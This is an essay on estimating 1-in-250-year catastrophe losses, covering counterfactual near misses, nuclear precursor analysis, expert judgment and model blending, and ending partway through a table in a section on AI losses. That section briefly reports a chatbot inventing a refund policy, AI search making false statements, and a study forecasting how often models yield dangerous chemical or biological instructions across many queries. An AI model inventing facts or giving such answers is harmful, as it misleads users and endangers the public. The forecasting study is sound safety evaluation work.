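
Limits are useful for discarding impossible results, such as the 1,000-year winds from the GEV fitted to 38 years of STORM's output. But a limit doesn't determine how often storms come near it. Suppose winds at a coastal site exceed 100 mph once in ten years and can never exceed 226 mph. If the winds above 100 mph follow a generalized Pareto distribution, the limit fixes the ratio of the scale σ to the shape ξ, but many pairs have that ratio, and they give different probabilities of winds near 226 mph.

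| Shape ξ | Scale σ (mph) | Upper limit (mph) | 250-year wind (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 12.6 | 226 | 135 |
| −0.25 | 31.5 | 226 | 170 |
| −0.5 | 63 | 226 | 201 |

The limit makes the fit easier because the analyst has to estimate one number instead of two, but that number still has to come from the storm record or a simulation.

The physical limit on storm intensity is, by itself, a poor guide to how often storms occur. The Persian Gulf's water is so warm that its potential intensity is 296 mph according to Masters, far above Miami's, but nobody has ever observed a tropical cyclone there. In the modelling he describes, a 1-in-30,000-year storm there had winds of 257 mph, still below the limit.

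An upper limit on rainfall often has almost no effect on the 250-year estimate. The GEV distribution for Athens gives a 250-year daily rainfall of about 153 mm, and truncating it at the PMP of 424 mm would lower that figure by about 0.1 mm. Similarly, the largest possible earthquake on a fault has little effect on the 250-year estimate if it recurs only every few thousand years.

It is harder to set an upper limit on losses than on wind or rain. Masters cites a NOAA estimate that raising a hurricane's winds from 180 to 215 mph multiplies its damage potential about fourfold, which implies that damage rises with roughly the eighth power of wind speed. A 5% error in the wind speed limit would then change the damage potential at that limit by almost half. Location can matter more. In KCC's estimates, losses differ fivefold between a repeat of the 1938 hurricane and an equally strong storm that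 hits Queens.

Treating PMP as a limit can also leave a loss out of the 250-year estimate that belongs there. Suppose an insurer covers property below 400 dams, each built to withstand PMP and no more, in catchments far enough apart that their storms are independent. If PMP is a true limit, the insurer can ignore floods from overtopped dams. But if rain exceeds PMP once in 100,000 years at each site, the chance that at least one dam overtops is about 0.4% a year, or 1 in 250.

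The one firm limit on an insurer's loss is the total it has promised to pay under its policies. For a whole market, that total is usually too high to help estimate the 250-year loss. In New York State, KCC estimates the 250-year hurricane loss at only about 2% of the value of insured property.

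## Past events made worse: near misses and altered histories

In September 2004, Hurricane Ivan was moving slowly towards New Orleans with winds of 140 mph. At one stage forecasters gave it a 25% chance of striking the city as an extreme storm, but it turned north and came ashore in Alabama. Loss records contain only the Alabama landfall, although the forecast was also evidence about the risk to New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina flooded a year later.

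The New Orleans version of Ivan is a downward counterfactual, which *Downward Counterfactuals* (Woo, 2025) defines as a thought about the past in which things turned for the worse. Gordon Woo, a risk analyst who developed the method at RMS, borrowed the term from psychology. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) starts from the view that history is only one of the courses events could have taken. Woo and two colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for insurers in *Reimagining history* (Lloyd's, 2017), a joint report by RMS and the London insurance market Lloyd's.

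### Counting a fraction of an event

The analysis has five steps:

1. Choose a real event, whether or not it caused a large loss.
2. List what could have gone differently, such as the track, the tide or the wind direction.
3. Arrange the possibilities in a tree, with one branch for each version of the event.
4. Give each branch a probability, for example from the forecasts made at the time.
5. Calculate the insurer's loss for each branch.

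Suppose a hurricane stays at sea as it passes a city and costs an insurer $0.2 billion. The table shows a made-up tree of possible outcomes, based on forecasts from two days earlier.

| Branch | Probability | Loss ($ billions) | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays offshore | 70% | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Strikes a thinly populated coast | 20% | 2 | 0.40 |
| Strikes the city | 10% | 30 | 3.00 |

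The average loss over the three branches is about $3.5 billion, almost eighteen times the recorded loss. The storm counts as a tenth of an event in the record of losses above $10 billion. If the record covers 50 years and no other storm adds to that count, the estimated rate of these losses rises from zero to 0.1/50, or once in 500 years.

With several kinds of near miss, the general formula is

annual rate of losses above L = Σ_j f_j × Σ_k P(H_k | I_j) × P(loss > L | H_k).

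Here I_j is a type of precursor, such as a hurricane heading for the city, and f_j is how often it occurs each year. H_k is a hazard that could follow, such as a landfall in the city. The middle factor, the chance that the precursor leads to the hazard, is the counterfactual part. The last factor comes from exposure and vulnerability, as in any catastrophe model.

The sum is right only if the analyst treats hits and misses alike. Suppose an average of five storms approach the city in 50 years, each with a 10% chance of striking it, so the expected number of hits is 0.5. An analyst who counts each hit as a full event and each miss as a tenth will get an average of 0.5 + 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 events, nearly double the true rate. Counting every approach as a tenth of an event, including the hits, gives the correct 0.5. It also reduces the standard error, just as including storms that missed the coast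 does in basin-wide hurricane models.

Making only the near misses worse biases the estimate upwards. For perils without a catastrophe model, the Lloyd's report avoids this bias by having the analyst build a catalogue of simulated periods from combinations of conditions, most of them harmless, and average the losses over all of them.

### Cases from the Lloyd's report

The table gives some of the report's examples.

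| Event | What could have differed | Probability given | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Ivan, 2004 | Stays on course for New Orleans | 25% | A loss like Katrina's |
| Solar storm, July 2012 | Erupts towards Earth | About 4% | $0.6–2.6 trillion economic cost |
| Boston storm surge, February 2013 | Arrives at high tide | About 1 in 6 | A 100-year flood |
| Hurricane Matthew, 2016 | Strikes Palm Beach as a Category 4 | None | Up to $30 billion insured in the US |
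| Hurricane Irma, 2017 | Strikes Miami as a Category 4 | None | $150 billion insured in the US |

Hurricane Matthew skirted the Florida coast and could have caused about ten times the loss it did. Irma came ashore on Florida's west coast, and RMS expected insured losses of $35–55 billion from that landfall. A less westerly track could have taken Irma to Miami, where Karen Clark estimated the loss would be about three to four times as high.

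The historical record already includes a Miami landfall, the Great Miami Hurricane of 1926, so Irma's near miss is more useful for estimating how often such losses might occur than how large they can be. An insurer needs the probability of the Miami track to use it that way, but the report does not give one. Among these five examples, only the solar storm has both a probability and a cost in money. RMS's *Reimagining History* (2017), a short article on the study, suggests that the WannaCry ransomware attack might have cost ten times as much if it had spread before Microsoft issued a patch, but it also gives no probability for this.

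Other cases show possible causes of loss that are missing from the loss record. In California's 1971 San Fernando earthquake, the crest of a dam sank about 10 metres, but the dam held. The reservoir had been at its maximum level the year before. According to a university study cited in the Lloyd's report, a failure could have caused 71,600 to 123,400 casualties. Californian earthquakes have killed about 200 people in the past 60 years, and fitting a curve to those deaths would not reveal the potential for a disaster on that scale.

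### Moving rainstorms across Germany

Voit and Heistermann (2024), in *A downward-counterfactual analysis of flash floods in Germany*, applied the idea to all of Germany. They built a catalogue of 17,302 heavy rainfall events from radar data for 2001 to 2022 and selected the ten most extreme, including the storm that caused the Ahr flood of July 2021. They moved each one to about 23,000 positions across the country, then used a simple model to calculate the flood peaks in 19,809 river catchments of up to 750 km².

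In 98% of the catchments, the worst moved storm gave a peak more than twice the highest one that the same model simulated for 2001–2022 with all the storms in the catalogue where they really fell. On average it was 5.3 times as high. A large gap is unsurprising, because each catchment had about 42,000 altered scenarios and only 22 years of real ones, and the factor of 5.3 is not a return period.

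At Altenahr, the model gave a peak of 1,004 m³/s for the real storm of July 2021, close to other reconstructions. Moving the storm by 75 km raised the peak to 1,311 m³/s, and 6% of the moved versions were worse than the original. Another storm had hit north-eastern Germany a month earlier and done little damage. It would have produced a peak of up to 1,651 m³/s if it had hit the Ahr instead.

The study gives no probabilities, but a rough one can be estimated by assuming that each storm was equally likely to fall at any of the positions. About 1% of the 38,871 scenarios that affected Altenahr exceeded the 2021 peak, which is about 390 of the 230,000 scenarios for all of Germany, or 0.17%. With ten storms in 22 years, such a flood would occur about once in 1,300 years. That is within the range of 450 to 8,663 years that hydrologists derived from the river's own history. The estimate leaves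 out storms outside the top ten, some of which might also have caused such a flood.

Voit and Heistermann found that five of the ten storms could have produced a higher peak at Altenahr than that of July 2021. Three of the five date from 2002 and 2013, so a search with this method in 2020 could have warned of floods more than four times the river's official 100-year flow. However, all three storms were most intense hundreds of kilometres away, in northern or eastern Germany.

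The warning depends on the assumption that the same rain could have fallen on the Ahr, and Voit and Heistermann call this assumption very strong. Hills affect where and how heavily it rains, but the moved storms are not adjusted for the terrain beneath them. When the researchers limited the moves to 50 km, the worst altered peak was still more than twice the highest original one in over 30% of catchments. In a follow-up, *Stay local or go global?* (2024), they note that scenarios become less credible the farther the rain is moved, and they restrict the search to nearby storms.

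### Nuclear incidents as fractions of an accident

The most developed version of this method is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) programme that dates from 1979. According to the programme's web page, *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts review every incident report that nuclear plants submit under the NRC's reporting rule, screen out the minor ones, and apply risk models of the individual plants to the rest.

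If an incident occurred, such as a loss of grid power, the analysts calculate the probability that it would lead to core damage, given the equipment that had failed. If equipment was out of order but no incident occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A result of one in a million or more generally makes the event a precursor. At one in 10,000 it is an important precursor, and at one in 1,000 a significant one.

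Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts examined 24 of them in detail, classed nine as precursors, and added a tenth that had no report. In July, the South Texas plant lost power from the grid and one reactor shut down automatically. The analysts estimated a four-in-a-million chance that this event would lead to core damage.

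Some plants have a higher threshold, so an event there can be excluded even if it is riskier than events that count at other plants. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant did not count because its probability was six in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million.

From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of power from the grid, account for about 65% of the total risk, and each had at least a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a core accident. If the total is a simple sum, it is at least 0.0003 expected core accidents in ten years. Because two incidents make up most of the total, its standard error is at least 46%, even if every probability is exactly right.

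This record is only a limited check on the plant risk models. Hunter found no new ways for components to fail and no change in the likelihood of accident sequences, which suggests that the models cover what has been going wrong. But the probabilities come from the NRC's plant models, so they cannot confirm those models, and Hunter does not compare the total with the accident rates the models predict. The absence of accidents is hardly a test either, because if the true total were 0.03, a hundred times the minimum, the chance of ten years without a core accident would still be 97%.

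Precursor data can be more useful for steps that happen often. Failures of emergency diesel generators, which supply a plant when the grid fails, led to 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the programme's highest three-year count. Analysts don't have to wait for an accident to compare such failures with the rates their models assume.

The space shuttle programme had similar data. Foam broke off the external tank on more than 80% of the missions with usable images, and the loss was serious on almost 10%. According to the Lloyd's report, multiplying that frequency by the chance of critical damage would have given the probability of losing a shuttle this way, but analysts seldom make that effort for near misses. In 2003, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return. A later section covers whether AI incidents could serve as precursors in this way.

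### Hindsight, weights and missing precursors

Once a disaster has happened, it is easy to find a near miss that pointed to it. The Lloyd's report pairs Ivan with Katrina, and Hurricane Irene, which narrowly spared New York in 2011, with Sandy a year later, but it does not count the near misses that no disaster followed. Supporters reply that ordinary practice is also biased by outcomes, because insurers investigate bad years and rarely ask how much luck contributed to good ones. The NRC guards against hindsight bias better by screening every report under fixed rules before anyone knows what will happen next.

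The weights depend on a model or a judgement, and small changes in the assumptions can change them a lot. The 4% for the solar storm assumes that the eruption would have hit Earth on only one day of the Sun's rotation, which takes about 25 days near its equator. If an eruption up to two days earlier or later would also have hit, the chance is 5 in 25, or 20%.

The probability assigned to a near miss also depends on when the forecast was made. Ivan had a 25% chance of striking New Orleans at one stage and practically none an hour before it reached Alabama. An analyst can use any lead time, provided it is the same for every storm. Choosing the most alarming forecast for each storm would overstate the rate. A similar choice arises in computer simulations. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (Finkel and O'Gorman, 2025) examines how far in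 advance to make small changes to a moderate simulated event to turn it into a severe one.

Supporters can also point out that some uses do not need exact probabilities. An insurer can test its capital against Irma striking Miami without knowing how likely that was, and according to the Lloyd's report, a board will find an altered real event easier to believe than an abstract scenario. Estimating a 1-in-250-year loss, however, requires probabilities for the altered events.

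Variants of one event are not independent evidence. Voit and Heistermann ran 230,000 scenarios from only ten storms, and a single storm from June 2013 produced the highest peak in 82% of the catchments. If the radar misjudged that storm's rainfall, most of the worst cases are wrong in the same direction, and moving the storms to more positions would not correct the error.

The hardest problem is an event with no recognisable precursor. The NRC's analysts can give an incident a high probability of core damage only if their model contains a path from one to the other. Woo (2019) argues in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* that short catalogues may lack the extreme events that matter most. The Lloyd's report recommends searching history systematically for events that could have led to such extremes, on the view that most disasters have happened before, nearly happened or could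 have happened.

Their best example is the Thai flood of 2011, which caused about $46 billion of damage, $12 billion of it insured. Similar rain had fallen on the same river basin in 1995, but many of the places that flooded in 2011 stayed dry then because two dams held back much of the water. In 2011 the dams were full by late September, after managers had kept the water high for fear of a shortage. An analyst who asked in 1995 what would have happened with full dams could have seen the danger. But the analyst would have had to think of varying the dams' water level as well as the rain, and the method has no rule for choosing what to vary.

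## Expert judgment and the weighting of competing models

An analyst who alters a past event has to judge how likely each version was. Most of the other methods also require judgement, for example about how far to move the Smethport storm or which slip-rate model to trust. Formal procedures exist for collecting such judgements, testing the people who give them and combining the answers.

### Cooke's classical model

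The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known of these procedures, the classical model, in the 1980s. It scores experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. In a study of storm damage, the analyst might ask for the strongest gust at a certain airport in a past storm.

For each question, the expert gives 5%, 50% (median) and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, from the lowest band to the highest.

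The calibration score tests whether they do. With N seed questions, let s_k be the share of truths that fell in band k and p_k the share that should have. The test statistic is

T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k),

which is zero when the shares match exactly. The score is the probability that an expert whose bands were exactly right would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table works this out for two experts and ten seeds.

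| | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truths below the 5% value | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Between the 5% value and the median | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Between the median and the 95% value | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| T | | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| Calibration score | | 0.002 | 0.7 |

Expert A was overconfident. Six of the ten truths fell outside ranges that should have missed only one.

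An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains the truth and every expert's values, and extends it by 10% on each side. If band k has probability p_k and covers a share r_k of that interval, the information score is Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k), which the analyst averages over the questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

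Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst scores this combination as if it were another expert and chooses the cutoff that gives it the highest score.

If A's ranges were always as narrow as in the example and B's always as wide, A would get about 7% of the weight before any cutoff, despite being thirty times as informative. Calibration usually outweighs informativeness. In the 33 studies examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

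### What ten seeds can test

Ten seed questions are a small sample. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between two experts would take 1,546 judgements.

The seeds also provide almost no test of an expert's tail estimates. A 250-year loss is the 99.6% quantile of the year's largest loss. If an expert's 99.6% quantiles were exactly right, the true values for all ten seeds would fall below them 96% of the time. If the true values exceeded those quantiles five times as often as they should, all ten would still fall below them 82% of the time. A good score on the seeds is evidence that an expert handles ordinary uncertainty well, but the analyst has to assume that this skill extends to rare events.

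The calculation of T also assumes that the seeds are independent. Ten questions about one storm season are not, because one surprise can push many answers the same way. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimated that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. His simplest correction replaces N in the formula with the effective number of seeds. If the ten seeds above were equivalent to six independent ones, A's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.03, and A's weight before any cutoff would rise from 7% to 52%. The effective number is hard to estimate because all the experts face the same set of true values, so a shared surprise looks the same as a shared bias.

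### Performance weights against equal weights

The simplest alternative to Cooke's weights is to weight every expert equally. Cooke and Goossens compared the two methods on 45 studies, and Cooke's weights scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison favoured Cooke's weights because it scored them with the same formula and seed questions used to set them.

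Colson and Cooke ran a fairer test on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, scored the result on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a result would be about 0.1%. The combined score for performance weights was typically 1.4 times that for equal weights, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights.

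Performance-weighted combinations of expert judgments had an advantage over equally weighted ones because their distributions were narrower. They were about twice as informative, but their calibration scores on new questions were only about 75% as high. That trade-off may be good for predicting an ordinary quantity, but it is less attractive for a 250-year loss, where a range that is too narrow is the more serious error.

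Other researchers left out one seed question at a time and got different results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the set to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one seed penalises his method unfairly. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the tosses come out half heads and half tails. If the experts are weighted by how well they predicted the tosses, they count equally and the combination gives 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, so the combination gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. Omitting any toss likewise shifts weight towards the expert who predicted it less well. Cooke is right about this bias, though his own test also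 reuses each seed in many overlapping splits. Colson and Cooke add that several teams' programs do not reproduce the results of the standard software, so some of the disagreement may come from the code.

### Logic trees and the SSHAC process

Earthquake specialists usually ask experts to weight models, whereas Cooke's method asks them to estimate quantities. They set out the choices in a logic tree, which branches at each uncertain decision, such as which slip-rate model to use. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at a branching point add up to one. Each path through the tree gives a complete version of the hazard model, weighted by the product of the weights along the path. UCERF3's 1,440 versions come from such a tree.

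At the site on the western Garlock fault, the four slip-rate models implied 650, 870, 1,160 and 2,970 years between earthquakes. If the models are given equal weights for illustration, the average of the four annual rates is one earthquake every 1,030 years. Averaging the four intervals instead gives 1,410 years, which understates the risk because the probability of an earthquake next year depends on the average rate.

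The weights need a defensible source. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, published a procedure for producing them. A SSHAC study aims to represent the full range of technically defensible interpretations, including minority ones. The procedure defines four levels of effort, and nuclear sites usually need one of the top two.

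At those levels, participants have separate roles. Proponents argue for their own models, and resource experts present data. Evaluators have to weigh every model on its merits, including those they would not use in their own research. Workshops cover the data first, then the competing models, and finally the preliminary results, so that evaluators can see how much each weight affects the hazard. A review panel follows the study from the start.

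Unlike Cooke's method, SSHAC does not score experts, partly because few questions about rare earthquakes have checkable answers. Instead, experts defend their judgments before reviewers, which can expose weak reasoning but cannot show whether a weight of 0.3 should have been 0.1. The logic tree can also omit an important model. Before 2011, a tree for north-eastern Japan whose branches all stopped at magnitude 8 would have assigned zero probability to that year's magnitude 9 earthquake, whatever the weights.

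### The hurricane panel of 2005

The hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005 cost US insurers over $80 billion. Until then, RMS had based the rates in its hurricane model on the average since 1900. In October 2005 it brought the scientists Jim Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Tom Knutson and Mark Saunders to Bermuda. According to *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*, written for RMS by Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat, the company asked them how many hurricanes would form in the Atlantic over the next five years, how many would strike the United States and the Caribbean, and how long the high activity since 1995 would last.

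The panel expected US landfalls to exceed the long-term average by about 20% for Category 1–2 hurricanes and about 35% for major hurricanes (Category 3–5). It expected the busy period to last at least another 10 to 15 years. When RMS built these rates into its model, estimated average annual losses rose by about 40% nationwide and by nearly 50% in Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast, according to Clark (2009).

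The table compares the forecast with what happened. The first two columns are five times the annual rates in Pielke (2009), *United States hurricane landfalls and damages*.

| US landfalls, 2006–2010 | Long-term average | RMS forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hurricanes | 7.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Major hurricanes | 3 | 4.5 | 0 |

One of the four landfalls came in 2007 and the other three in 2008. A Poisson process would produce four or fewer landfalls about 2% of the time at the RMS rate and 13% of the time at the long-term rate. The outcome favours the long-term rate, but both forecasts were too high, and five years are too few to establish which rate is better. Pielke argued that it would take decades to tell a skilful forecast from a lucky one.

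The Atlantic was active in some of these years. In 2010 it had 12 hurricanes and none struck the United States, which had never happened before with so many, according to WeatherWatch's *2010 atlantic hurricanes lots of bark fortunately no bite*. The weak step was inferring US landfalls from Atlantic activity. Pielke calculated that since 1966 the number of named storms in a season had explained only about 21% of the variation in US hurricane landfalls. He also showed that activity had increased mainly in the far eastern Atlantic, far from the US coast.

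The way RMS ran the panel also drew criticism. *82 billion prediction* (Pielke, 2010) quotes an investigation by the Herald-Tribune, a Florida newspaper, which reported that all four scientists believed hurricane activity was rising and that RMS simply averaged their estimates. Elsner wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested a shift towards the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time. "We were just winging it," Elsner told the paper. Emanuel later doubted that anyone could predict major hurricanes over five years.

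RMS had a reasonable case for taking a five-year view of hurricane risk, because rising sea temperatures cast doubt on the assumption that hurricane rates stay constant. *Estimating rates of land falling US hurricanes on a 5-year timescale* (Coughlin, Turner and colleagues, 2010), an RMS study, reported that simple statistical models would have predicted past landfalls significantly better than the long-term average. But the company also wanted the expert panel's authority. Its chief research officer, Robert Muir-Wood, told Institutional Investor that the five-year view would have been "less credible if we said it on our own" (*RMS estimates 40 increase in modelled hurricane losses*).

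A second panel, of seven scientists, reviewed a range of statistical models in October 2006 and kept the forecast almost unchanged, according to Insurance Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006). In later rounds, RMS built the models and the experts weighted them. Pielke, who took part in 2008, wrote that a group of monkeys would have given the same result. His criticism of the design has merit, because when most of the models are above the long-term average, nearly any weighted combination of them will be too. Twenty RMS models for 2007–2012 ranged from 8% below that average to 43% above it.

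Two competing firms, AIR and EQECAT, also introduced short-term models in 2006 that put losses 35% to 40% above the long-term figure. Their agreement with RMS was weaker evidence than it seemed because Emanuel and Elsner had reviewed AIR's method. AIR later cut its increase to 16%. Moody's *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* describes a later edition of the RMS model that offers both long-term and five-year rates.

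### Combining a judged rate with a record

Bayes' rule gives a way to revise a judged rate as data arrive. For events that follow a Poisson process, the analyst can express the judgement as an imaginary record of a events in b years, so that the judged rate is a/b. After n real years with k events, the revised rate is

(a + k) / (b + n).

This is the mean of the updated distribution when the rate has a gamma prior. The table starts from a judged rate of 1 in 250 and adds 50 years of data.

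| Weight of the judgement | Imaginary events | After 50 quiet years | After one event in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 2 | 1 in 275 | 1 in 183 |
| 50 years | 0.2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 83 |

Both rows start from the same best estimate but give the expert judgement different weights. If the judgement counts as 500 years of data, 50 years of observations hardly change the estimate, whereas if it counts as 50 years, a single event in that period triples it.

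The analyst can work out the weight from the range an expert gives for the rate. A weight of 500 years corresponds to a 90% range from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 105. Experts are often overconfident, as expert A was, and a range that is too narrow gives their judgement too much weight. With a weight of 2,000 years, the estimate would stay at about 1 in 256 after 50 years without an event and move only to 1 in 228 if one occurred in that time.

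The same formula applies to the hurricane panel's rate of 0.9 major landfalls a year. If that rate had been given the same weight as 20 years of data, five years without a major landfall would have lowered it to 0.72. The same five years would have lowered the long-term rate of 0.6, which is based on more than a century of data, only to about 0.57.

### Blending vendor models

Many large insurers license catastrophe models from more than one vendor, and these can give very different losses for the same portfolio. Some insurers pick one model for each region and peril. Others blend several, weighting each by how well it matches their own claims and how much they trust its science.

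Models can be blended by averaging either their losses at each return period or their annual probabilities of exceeding each loss. Suppose two models put the 250-year loss at $10 billion and $30 billion, and in both the loss grows by 41% each time the return period doubles. Averaging the losses gives $20 billion. Probabilities can be averaged by, for example, drawing half of the simulated years from each model's event set. The annual probability of exceeding $20 billion is 0.1% in the first model and 0.9% in the second. The average is 0.5%, or 1 in 200, so the blended 250-year loss is higher, at $22.4 billion.

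When an insurer does not know which model is right, averaging the models' probabilities is sounder than averaging their losses at a fixed probability, which hides part of the disagreement between them. Colson and Cooke report the same problem with experts. In 18 of 33 studies, averaging experts' quantiles gave distributions so overconfident that they were rejected at the 5% level.

A blended estimate also depends on which models the insurer considers. Charles Watson and Mark Johnson built 972 hurricane models for Florida's model review commission by combining nine wind models, four models of surface friction, nine of damage to wooden buildings and three ways of generating storms. The highest and lowest loss estimates were very far apart in most Florida counties. Guin, a research executive at Verisk, objects that this range may overstate the uncertainty, because many of the combinations fit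 past losses badly and parts that work well separately may not work together. Verisk sells a competing model, but the objection is fair. Past losses can rule out some of the 972 models, even if they provide little evidence about the tails of the rest.

### One tuned model or an ensemble

A single vendor's model has uncertain settings too, such as how much water a flood wall holds back. Modellers usually adjust these until the model reproduces past losses, then deliver one version. Lamb, Haylock and colleagues (2025) describe this calibration in *Using an ensemble of flood catastrophe models* as choosing one member from an ensemble of models with different settings. To test how a short loss record affects the choice, they generate a record from one member with known settings, then select a model as if the record were real.

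A short record can lead a modeller to choose the wrong model. Suppose three versions of a flood model produce a loss above $1 billion on average 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 times a year, and the middle version is correct. A modeller has a 20-year record and keeps the version under which the observed number of these losses is most probable. The modeller chooses the middle version only if the record contains exactly two such losses, which happens 27% of the time. The modeller chooses the version with the lowest rate 41% of the time and the one with the highest rate 32% of the time.

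The insurer could instead keep every version consistent with the record and weight each by how probable it makes the record. With two large losses in 20 years, the three versions would get 31%, 45% and 24% of the weight. If the losses have a heavy tail (ξ = 0.5, with the scale chosen so that the 250-year losses are $3.5, $5.0 and $7.1 billion), the blended 250-year loss is $5.2 billion. That is close to the tuned version's $5.0 billion, but the insurer can also see that versions from $3.5 to $7.1 billion fit its experience almost as well. Running a full catastrophe model many times takes a lot of computing time, and the ensemble covers only the settings that the modelers chose to vary.

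### Counting the same record twice

Each of these methods can use the historical record implicitly. An expert who judges a rate at 1 in 250 may have based that figure on the same 50 quiet years that the analyst then adds as data. If the judgement had the weight of 50 years of data, the update would lower the rate to 1 in 500 without any new information. An event can also be counted twice. In the table above, one event raised the rate to 1 in 183 when the judgement had the weight of 500 years. Updating that figure again with the same 50 years would raise it to 1 in 150.

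Three vendor models fitted to the same US landfalls are not independent, so blending them adds less information than their number suggests. By the formula used for river gauges, three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 carry the information of about 1.15 independent ones. If the insurer then gives more weight to the models that best match past losses, it favors models for reproducing data that the vendors had probably used to tune them.

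An analyst can avoid some double counting of the insurer's losses by asking experts for their estimates before showing them those losses, and by keeping a few years of claims out of the calibration to use as a test. If the experts already know the loss record, the analyst should leave it out of the update.

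## Which methods carry over to catastrophic AI losses

By October 2026, AI systems had caused incidents, lawsuits and claims, but no catastrophic insured loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the sums at stake have grown. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025 a solar company in Minnesota sued Google, claiming it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. US consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI that year, 140% more than in 2024, and some of the newer cases concern deaths.

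The report's contributors come from insurers, AI developers and universities. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and so stands to gain if the market grows. Agents are programs, built on large language models, that plan and act with little supervision, for example by moving money or changing software. An insurer of businesses that use them needs an estimate of its 250-year loss for the same reasons as an insurer of houses in Florida, but it has almost none of the same evidence.

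### Loss records that age within months

Insurers usually enter a new market with limited cover and expand it as claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues expect this approach to fail for AI because the technology changes faster than the data arrive. The length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year, while claims data can take a year or more to affect an insurer's pricing.

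A record without catastrophes also rules out very little. If the annual probability of an AI catastrophe had been constant since ChatGPT appeared about four years ago, four years without one would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a probability as high as 53%. The probability has almost certainly changed, so even that weak bound may not hold for next year. A 1-in-250-year AI loss still has a clear meaning for the coming year, but the figure would need revising every few months.

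Analysts can adjust past AI incidents for growing exposure, much as normalization adjusts old hurricane losses. Trout's company built one index of AI incidents and another of AI usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The adjustment also covers only how often incidents happen, and Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. A count of chatbot errors from 2023 also gives no information about agents that can authorise payments.

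### Extrapolating from tests to deployment

There are too few large AI losses to fit an extreme value distribution. But extreme value theory can also be applied to the probability that a model produces a harmful answer, which developers can measure in advance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a few hundred test queries to predict what a model would do across tens of thousands of queries.

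A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that the model refuses a hundred times may still succeed on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer to a given query its elicitation probability, p. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0. The highest score among n queries should then rise in a straight line with the logarithm of n, which means that

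−ln p(n) = C × n^(−d),

where p(n) is the probability for the riskiest query in n. They estimate C and d from the ten highest scores in the test. The table uses made-up values, C = 64 and d = 0.3, for which −ln p halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
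| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A developer who asked each of 1,000 queries once would probably see no harmful answers, but the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce a harmful answer about once in seven attempts.

The team, mostly from the AI developer Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared the method with a baseline that fits a lognormal curve to all the queries. The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast from each approach missed, calculated from its average error.

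| Forecast | Extreme value method | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
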